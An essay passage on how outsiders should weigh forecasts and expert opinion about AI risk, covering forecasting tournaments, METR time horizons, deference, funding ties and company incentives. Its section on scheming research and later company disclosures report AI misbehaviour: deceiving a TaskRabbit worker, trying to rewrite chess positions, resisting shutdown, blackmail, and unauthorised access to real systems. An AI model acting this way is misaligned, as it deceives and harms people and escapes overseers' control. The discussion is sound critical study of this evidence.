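People who took part give more ordinary reasons. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, saw only some of the 169 participants, but none with substantial expertise in machine learning. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his complaint that the organisers spread the discussion too thinly over dozens of questions. A few months before ChatGPT came out, many superforecasters told him that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Other participants said they lost interest after waiting a week or more for replies to their comments. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

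The experts may also have been unusual. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so some of them probably already had settled views about AI. People who spend months of their spare time debating the end of the world are also likely to be more open to the idea than the average specialist.

The institute then ran a smaller project that removed several of these excuses. It recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI, and each spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Ezra Karger, who helped lead both projects, described the result in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). At the start, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Karger said the groups came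 to understand each other's arguments well but barely converged. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives their estimates as 20% and 0.12%.

Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important work by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about how soon the danger would come, since they roughly agreed about the very long run. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause a terrible outcome, such as extinction or the death of half of humanity, within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

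Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds about 2100. The best one they found was whether an independent body such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Learning the answer would, on average, close about one point of the 25-point gap. A "yes" would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought that answer only about 1% likely. So although participants had agreed on what to watch for, they expected to still disagree in 2030.

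People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. An employee of the institute expects that experts and superforecasters would shift much less, and that is probably right. But even a shift one-thousandth as large would be far larger than the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

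### What happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists how much probability each group had given to the AI results that actually occurred:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
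| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so than the experts. The four results weren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this raised all four scores. The table is therefore closer to a record of one surprise than of four, and the experts had given that surprise two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together would make the full set of results about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts, but this overstates their advantage because it treats the results as independent.

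The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 by 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology, so knowing which group was more optimistic wouldn't have been enough to tell which to believe.

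Over all 38 questions, the experts (each judged on their own field) and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits simple methods. Even so, Tetlock had found much the same with political experts. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

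The most important result for AI safety is that participants who made more accurate short-run predictions did not differ clearly from the others in their views of long-run risks. The institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

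The most accurate quarter of participants didn't mostly side with either the worried experts or the sceptical superforecasters, so the tournament gave outsiders who don't understand the arguments no reason to follow one group over the other. Goldman hoped track records could provide such a reason, and the tournament was probably the best attempt so far to obtain one.

Thirty-eight questions are too few to rule out a weak link, and only a handful of them were about AI. The experts' better results on AI progress count in their favour, because someone who expects powerful AI too late will also expect its dangers too late. But they count only slightly, because a person can correctly predict how well a model will do at mathematics and still be wrong about whether it will obey. In a questionnaire after the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that AI would be able to replace human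 labour cheaply by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Most of the gap between the two groups remained even when they assumed the same AI capabilities.

Waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle the matter either. The superforecasters put the chance of survival at 99.62% and the experts put it at 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.03.

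The people with the best reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted others' forecasts, gave lower risks of extinction by AI. Their median was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts, though the expert figure comes from only five people. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting one another. They are a small group who have discussed forecasting together for years, so they may already know each other's views.

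### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month until 2028, it puts new questions to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy. In the first three rounds, the four groups of experts gave similar forecasts about AI progress, with about as many statistically significant differences as chance alone would produce.

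One of LEAP's best-known early results was wrong as first reported. The institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI writes prizewinning novels and does years of research in days. But it had asked panellists what *percentage of the panel* would choose each of three scenarios, at the end of 2030, as the best description of what had happened. An expert who saw only a 5% chance of rapid progress could still answer 25% if she expected a quarter of her colleagues to call moderate progress rapid. After readers objected, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

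One event that the panel forecast in mathematics has already happened. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of very hard mathematical questions, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, in November 2026. The proof doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong, but it came surprisingly early. If the chance was the same in every year, the forecast implies only about an 8% chance of success by the end of November 2026. Most panellists probably thought AI was more likely to succeed in later years, which would make their implied chance of a proof this early even lower.

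### Hours of work as a test

METR's time horizons offer a more regular check on forecasts. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it is expected to complete 80% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this measures how hard the tasks are and doesn't mean that an AI can work alone for that long. The 80% horizon is also much shorter than the 50% horizon. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

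In LEAP's eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours, meaning that it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take people eight hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median answers of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The longest horizon when the survey began was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the experts expected 3.4 hours and the superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey began, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was most of the increase the panel had expected by the end of the year.

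In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27 hours is a 50% horizon, so comparing it with the panel's forecasts requires a rough conversion to an 80% horizon. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth or a sixth of the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5, it would now be about 5 hours. If it has doubled every 3.6 months since May, it would be nearly 11 hours. Either way, the forecasts for the end of 2026 were very probably too low, and a model may reach an eight-hour horizon years before the panel's median dates, if one hasn't already.

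In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did, but by April 2026 they expected the eight-hour mark two years sooner. They seem to have learned from the clear feedback they received on AI benchmarks in the meantime, as Kahneman and Klein would predict, but they have had no such feedback on extinction.

Some forecasts have also overestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly good arguments that models might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's was little more than two hours. A commenter on tdo's post noted that the fastest curve in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically, showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Mythos still hadn't reached that in May 2026.

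A forecaster can also be too quick to admit a mistake. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, the best model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, but the comparison is loose because METR changed the tasks in between.

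METR's measurements are uncertain. Cotra's 12 hours had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the best models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever assumptions he varied. The horizons were less stable, and a consistent error in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that equal steps on METR's scale aren't equally hard. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So METR's data are better for checking whether somebody foresaw the speed of progress than whether they predicted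 an exact number of hours.

Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse when METR tested their judgement. METR's staff asked the models to design new tests for AI and found none of the designs useful. A forecast of rapid progress in software and slow progress in judgement would have been right so far, and Kapoor and colleagues came fairly close to making one.

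### AI forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions for testing them. By mid-2026 the best AI forecasters were roughly level with the best humans, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In a recent tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, with about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and wars, humans took the first two places and an AI came third. Luck plays a large part in these contests. Partway through the next one, the same AI was fortieth, and only two of the humans from the previous top ten were in the top ten again.

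Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI will never do much better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because these events depend too much on chance. If the current trend continues, the next year or two should show whether they are right.

AI forecasters are cheap and fast. One took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance of halving the number of colds in the United States by 2040. It gave 7%, a rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Their agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because all three may have relied on the same published facts, and nobody will know the right answer until 2040.

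For AI safety, these systems have the same weakness as human superforecasters. They have a good record on questions that are resolved within months, but nobody has tested them on unprecedented events decades away. The blog's author asked two of them how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, which is a goal of his own movement. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was outside what they are good at, and admitted that it looked bad to reject their advice the first time it conflicted with his views. He may well be right about their limits, but someone who dislikes a forecast can nearly always say the same. Using them to estimate the chance of an AI takeover is harder still, because whether such systems can be trusted is part of the question.

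An AI forecaster with an excellent record could also make everyone else less accurate. In *Track Records*, Huang built a computer model in which scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin, sees everybody's past accuracy, and blends her own conclusion with the opinions of those who have predicted best so far. These scientists ended up less accurate than those in a version where they ranked one another in the same way but relied only on their own tosses, and the scientists they ranked highest were less reliably the best informed. Early success is partly luck, and when everyone follows the few who predicted best at first, their mistakes spread before the evidence can correct them. At $8 a question, thousands of analysts and officials could soon be taking advice from the same two or three AI forecasters.

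## How much is agreement worth when experts influence one another?

If thousands of officials asked the same AI forecaster about a risk, their agreement would be worth only one forecast. Human experts learn from one another too, so an outsider who hears many of them agree has to work out how much of that agreement is repetition.

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be right more often than the individual voters, a result now called the jury theorem. If eleven judges vote on a yes/no question, and each is right 60% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. With 101 such judges, it will be right about 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven will be right only about 25% of the time, and adding more judges makes it worse. A large majority of experts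 is therefore reassuring only if each of them does better than a coin flip on the kind of question being asked, and nobody has shown this for AI takeover.

The theorem also assumes that the judges don't copy one another. If ten of the eleven repeat what the eleventh says, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single judge.

### When a follower adds evidence

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. An outsider who hears them agree with him should ask how much more likely their agreement is if he is right than if he is wrong. They would agree either way, so their agreement is not evidence that he is right. The same is true of a less slavish follower who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, whether or not the guru is right.

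Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds that it is true are 1 to 1. If an expert is three times as likely to accept the claim when it is true as when it is false, each expert who accepts it independently triples the odds. Five such experts raise the odds to 243 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3). If one expert accepts the claim and four others copy that expert, the odds rise only to 3 to 1.

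Many real experts fall in between. Suppose the other four read the first expert's argument and check it separately, and each accepts 90% of the true claims they check and 45% of the false ones. Each one who agrees then doubles the odds that the first expert's claim is true.

| Who accepts the claim | Odds that it is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One expert and four copiers | 3 to 1 | 75% |
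| One expert and four people who check the argument | 48 to 1 | 98% |
| Five independent experts | 243 to 1 | 99.6% |

Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can add evidence. She can reach the conclusion independently, for example through a separate experiment. Or she can start from the first expert's reasons, look for objections he never considered, and agree only once she has answered them. Her agreement counts as evidence in both cases because she might have noticed if he was wrong.

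A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If three independent experts accept a claim, while one expert and nine copiers reject it, the odds are 27 to 3, or 9 to 1, in favour of the claim. Goldman says he wouldn't tell a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists, because he assumes that creationists depend more on the opinions of their leaders.

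Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he thinks Goldman's principle is false because a follower may have had good reasons for choosing whom to follow. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain this with Coady's example of a weather forecaster whose followers may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting.

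Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, and a forecaster predicts rain. You think he is equally likely to be a good forecaster, who is right 90% of the time, or a fraud, who is right half the time. His prediction is then 70% likely to be right. If you learn that several sensible people who know his record rely on him, you might become 90% sure that he is a good forecaster, which makes his prediction 86% likely to be right. Their trust in him is evidence of rain, though they know nothing about the weather. But however many people trust him, they can't make you more than 90% sure of rain. Two good forecasters who independently predicted rain would make you almost 99% sure.

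Goldman's calculation takes the guru's reliability as given, while Coady's reply applies when the outsider is still unsure of it. Someone who has never heard of Christiano learns something about his reliability when she finds out that a leading AI company and the US government both gave him important jobs. She learns almost nothing more about AI takeover from the hundredth person who repeats his estimate.

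Experts can also rely on the same evidence without relying on each other's opinions. In a case that Alves and Posselt take from Lackey, two specialists separately read a new book and both believe what it says. Lackey thinks the second specialist's agreement still adds something, because each brings her own knowledge to the book. That seems right, but a mistake in the book that neither could have spotted will mislead them both. Weatherson (2021) similarly argues in *Mixing Expert Opinion* that when two trusted experts disagree, what to believe depends on how their evidence is related, including how much of it they share.

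### How a whole field can end up copying

Sensible people can all end up copying each other without meaning to. Suppose a bag holds three marbles, either two red and one blue or two blue and one red. Students take turns to draw a marble in secret, put it back, and announce which colour they think is in the majority. A student who finds the evidence evenly balanced announces the colour she drew. If the first two students both announce red, the third should announce red even if she has drawn a blue marble, because two red draws outweigh one blue. Everyone after her should also announce red, whatever they draw, so from the third student on, the announcements add no information about the bag.

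Economists call this an information cascade. If the bag is mostly red, the first two draws are both red with probability 4/9 and both blue with probability 1/9. If they differ, they cancel out and the process starts again. The group therefore settles on the wrong colour one time in five. *An Information Cascade* (The Noisy Channel, 2010) gives the same figure for its own marble example. If the students could see each other's marbles instead of only hearing guesses, the chance of a wrong answer would soon shrink almost to nothing. A hundred students who agree in a cascade give an observer only as much evidence as two marbles.

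Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive could easily spread in this way. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* warns that people who all get their dates from the same ten or so sources may hold them too firmly, because they think they have more evidence than they do. They may also come to believe the community has more or less worked out the question. Groups of friends may settle on similar dates just because they talk to each other most.

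An October 2022 survey asked users of LessWrong and the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, whose AI timelines they deferred to most, second most and third most, and 91 people answered. *Deference on AI timelines* reports that respondents most often named either themselves or Ajeya Cotra, with each answer at least twice as common as any other. The next most common answers, in no particular order, were Christiano, Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. The organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano under Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, because their views relied on similar assumptions or arguments.

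The survey was small and is now old. Anyone could answer, so the respondents probably weren't typical even of forum users. They may also have exaggerated their independence. One commenter suspected that people like to say they have their own view, and that some of the people named less often were themselves deferring to those named more often. But if the answers are roughly right, a newcomer who heard similar dates from five forum users in 2022 might have heard Cotra's estimate several times. That repetition wouldn't have shown whether her estimate was good.

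### Money, offices and friendships

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder in the field. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient gave $409 million in 2025, out of roughly $570 million from all the funders listed. The next largest, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million. These figures are rough, may include some money twice, and exclude what AI companies and governments themselves spend on safety. Coefficient's share may be falling, since the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, expects to give $250 million in 2026.

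Funders that look separate can also share a donor. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million in grants from the main 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder. He has helped pay for a new funder, Lightcone Commons, as well. But both the Fund and Lightcone Commons use their own evaluators to recommend grants, so they may well back people whom Coefficient would turn down.

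A dominant funder can influence what people propose as well as who gets paid. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He advises wealthy donors for a living, which he admits is a conflict of interest. He writes about charities in general, so the meetings may not have involved AI safety. But Coefficient Giving has said that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source, which suggests they share some of his concern.

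Funding can produce agreement even among researchers who formed their views independently. Suppose a funder supports only researchers who already think AI takeover is a serious danger. Anyone who surveys the grantees will find that they all hold this view, and would find the same if the danger were imaginary. Their agreement therefore adds nothing to the funder's own judgement. Real funders are less strict, so their grantees' agreement is worth something, though less than the number of grantees suggests.

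The personal ties are close too. Transformer, which describes them in most detail, reports that nearly every AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. METR, which tests the companies' models, began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and its founder and several of its researchers came from those companies. At the time of the article, Christiano's spouse was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its primary funder. If anything, this makes Transformer's criticism more credible, since a publication would normally be expected to go easy on its funder.

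None of this is unusual for a small field, and academics often marry each other too. People who trust each other can also share results quickly. But these close ties make it easier for a few people's opinions to determine what everyone works on. Transformer's example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a model by studying its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. In 2024, two academics who work on the subject gave more innocent reasons: "there is free pizza", students need advisers, and funders need people to fund.

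Ideas also spread through the field's institutions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions as ways the community develops and spreads its ideas. Someone who chose her career on the community's advice, learned the arguments on its forum and won one of its prizes may still think for herself, but outsiders have little evidence that she does.

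### Apes and scheming

In July 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute argued that such closeness might be affecting the science. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. An AI system schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it.

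A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". The researchers who raised her wrote down her most impressive feats without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, dreamed of taking his own chimpanzee, Nim, to Africa as an interpreter. But when Terrace recorded and analysed Nim's exchanges with his trainers, he found that they had been prompting the signs without realising it. One 16-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated demands for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funding for the field collapsed.

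Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming. Some of the best-known evidence is anecdotal. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and had pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

Other studies don't rule out more ordinary explanations. One counted an unexpected chess move as a possible attempt to cheat, though the model might just have played badly. Summerfield and colleagues do accept the study's conclusion about OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. In several experiments, researchers gave a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down, and reported that it sometimes resisted shutdown.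 This might be an effect of the conflicting instructions rather than a sign of danger, since a model told to recommend one dessert but also told that another was better might waver in the same way.

They also say that most of the papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a "tight-knit community" that already expected extremely capable AI soon. They see a constant risk of bias and groupthink, though they don't try to measure how much these have affected the results. They ask for more careful experiments because they think the danger of scheming deserves to be taken seriously.

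If they are right about the methods, agreement between studies is worth less than it appears, even if no researcher copied another's conclusion. In one well-known experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee in a scenario that ruled out other ways of reaching its goal. If ten teams used scenarios like that, a flaw in the design could mislead all ten.

Defenders of this research have good replies to some of the criticism. One clear case of deception is enough to refute the claim that a model never deceives anyone, although it can't show how often deception happens. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, since watching someone play a gangster on stage tells us little about what that person is like. But the helpful assistant is also a role, and it is the one that users deal with. If the assistant sends a blackmail email, the fact that the model was playing a part doesn't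 reduce the harm to the victim.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that the experiments are often unrealistic and lack clear hypotheses. It also notes that some of the criticism came from people who had run them. It still finds the behaviour concerning, and proposes tracking incidents in real use. This would help with the problem of shared methods, because no researcher has designed those situations to produce bad behaviour.

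The dispute is also mildly reassuring about the field's independence. The critics work at an institute that tests AI systems for the same dangers, and they published their objections under their own names. Goldman thinks an outsider can presume scientists are partly independent if she has reason to expect them to criticise each other. A finding about scheming that survives such criticism deserves more confidence than one that only sympathetic colleagues have read.

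### Are the sceptics copying too?

People with close ties may agree because the same evidence convinced them. Doctors who trained together all believe that smoking causes lung cancer, but the evidence would have persuaded them even if they had never met. Some people who worry about AI probably held that view before they moved into the same offices. Their estimates of the risk also differ too much for simple copying, since the answers at the February 2026 summit ran from 5% to 95%. But people can disagree about the size of a risk and still have picked up the same assumptions from each other, such as that AI far more capable than humans could arrive soon.

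The mainstream researchers who dismissed alignment as a fringe subject may also have been copying their colleagues. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that these researchers felt the suspicion people have of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Someone can distrust the people making an argument without ever examining the argument. A researcher who dismissed alignment because respected colleagues did would have dismissed it whether or not the danger was real, so by Goldman's test his opinion adds nothing to theirs.

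Field found that most of his participants knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, which suggests that many researchers hadn't studied the case for worrying. Coady's reply to Goldman could defend their dismissal of it, because experienced scientists may be good at spotting cranks even in subjects they haven't studied. They have probably been right about most of the fringe movements they ignored. But if they dismissed the case on those grounds, their dismissal is evidence about the kind of people who were worried, and only indirectly about AI.

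An outsider can learn more from people who break with their own group. Hinton came to fear something he and his peers had always assumed would be good, so a wish to fit in is unlikely to explain why he changed his mind. A safety researcher who decided the risk was tiny, and lost friends or a grant by saying so, would deserve extra attention for the same reason. But if other researchers started to worry only because Hinton did, an outsider who counts them too is mostly counting Hinton again.

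## How much weight should AI companies' executives and staff get?

The people who know most about the newest AI systems work for the companies that build them. They use models the public hasn't heard of yet and see training records and failures that outsiders never see. But their salaries, shares and reputations depend on those companies doing well. Hardwig let laypeople refuse to defer to an expert with an interest in the outcome, but applying that rule strictly would mean ignoring nearly everyone with inside knowledge. It is more useful to ask which conclusion a person's interest favors, and to give extra weight to statements that go against that interest.

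### Executives and technical staff

A chief executive sees a summary of almost everything, including unreleased results and plans for the next model. He can also make some of his forecasts come true by choosing what to build. But he is usually talking to investors, customers or legislators, and a careless remark can hurt the company. An engineer has first-hand knowledge of the system, but often of only one part. Transformer reports that access varies within companies, and that some employees say they have little more access than academics do. A job at OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that someone has seen anything relevant to a particular claim.

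Employees can also misjudge what they see. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The first figure measures the speed of individual work and the second measures the company's progress, which can be slower because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. Staff are probably better witnesses to particular events, such as something a model did in a test, than to the progress of the whole company.

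### Playing danger down and talking it up

A company that admits its product is dangerous invites regulation and lawsuits and worries its customers. When tobacco companies learned from their own research that smoking greatly raised the risk of lung cancer, they set out to confuse the public. Transformer draws the comparison with tobacco but accuses AI companies of a different tactic, which it calls safety-washing. AI companies' leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic, then present themselves as the responsible people who must build it first. On this view, the warning is a kind of advertisement, because a machine that could end civilisation must be very powerful. Some critics add that strict rules would burden small rivals more than large companies.

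Some AI executives warned about the technology before they had an AI product to sell, which suggests the warnings were not only advertising. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014. These remarks are good evidence that both men were sincere then, but weaker evidence of what either has believed since he had a product.

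Most of the later warnings required little sacrifice. In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but it committed them to nothing. That March, Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. Anthropic did make a sacrifice in 2022, when it held back the finished first version of Claude, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company in the world.

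Altman's views on regulation have also changed. He told the US Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license powerful models, but by 2025 he was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. This is probably because companies find regulation easier to support when it is a long way off. The theory that he wanted licences to hold back smaller rivals fits less well, because he dropped the idea when his company was well placed to use it.

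The two accusations can both be true. A company gains if people believe that future AI will be enormously powerful and that its present models are safe, and Anthropic's publications about its present models do seem to lean towards reassurance. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report and added that it had plausibly passed that mark. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was literally consistent with that number but would have given readers the wrong impression.

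Statements that go against a company's interests deserve more trust, because the company has little to gain by inventing them. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were taking security tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

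Interest can also distort opinion without anyone being dishonest. People who think building advanced AI is indefensible rarely take jobs doing it, and those who come to think so tend to leave. This may be one reason people in industry were the most likely in Field's survey to call catastrophic risks overstated.

### Forecasts with dates

Checking executives' past forecasts is another way to test whether they exaggerate. Musk told *The New York Times* in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. He was wrong. GPT-5, released a month after his deadline, had only a modest time horizon.

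Amodei's forecasting record is mixed. In August 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour. That was roughly right. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later he could point to teams at Anthropic for which this was true, but it wasn't true of software in general. Also in March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis makes that forecast look more plausible for mathematics, but models did badly when METR tested their research judgement, so "most disciplines" still looks doubtful.

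In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that could come up with novel insights. The mathematical results AI models produced in autumn 2026 clearly showed he was right, though the most famous one came from a rival's model.

These are a few remarks that people happened to remember, and most executives' predictions are too vague to score. But they suggest that executives have been right about the direction of progress and often too early about the date. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected AI progress to come later than it did, so an outsider who had ignored executives as salesmen would have been more surprised by recent progress than one who had added a few years to their dates. As with the tournament, though, being right about progress is only slight evidence of being right about danger.

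### What company researchers can publish

Companies also decide which of their researchers' findings outsiders see. According to Transformer, firms such as DeepMind and OpenAI began tightening control over what staff could publish around 2022, as they started to sell products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications and commented mostly on how a paper would look rather than whether it was correct. Another former researcher there said claims about how good AI would be had to clear a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

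Such a filter can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company's researchers finish ten reassuring studies and ten worrying ones, and the reviewers approve nine of the reassuring studies and three of the worrying ones. Outsiders see twelve papers, three-quarters of them reassuring, although the research was evenly split. The distortion may be larger than this, because researchers who expect a refusal may never start the work. The former employee said this did affect which projects people took on.

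The evidence for this is a few people's recollections, mostly about one company. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he suspects that would be harder now. If the accounts are right, a worrying paper from a company should count for more than a reassuring one, because the worrying paper had to get past reviewers who would have preferred not to publish it.

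### Staff who speak out

Some employees bypass the filter or leave. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected refusing to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public. Few people would risk so much for an opinion they didn't hold, so his refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right, since sincere people at the same company disagreed with him.

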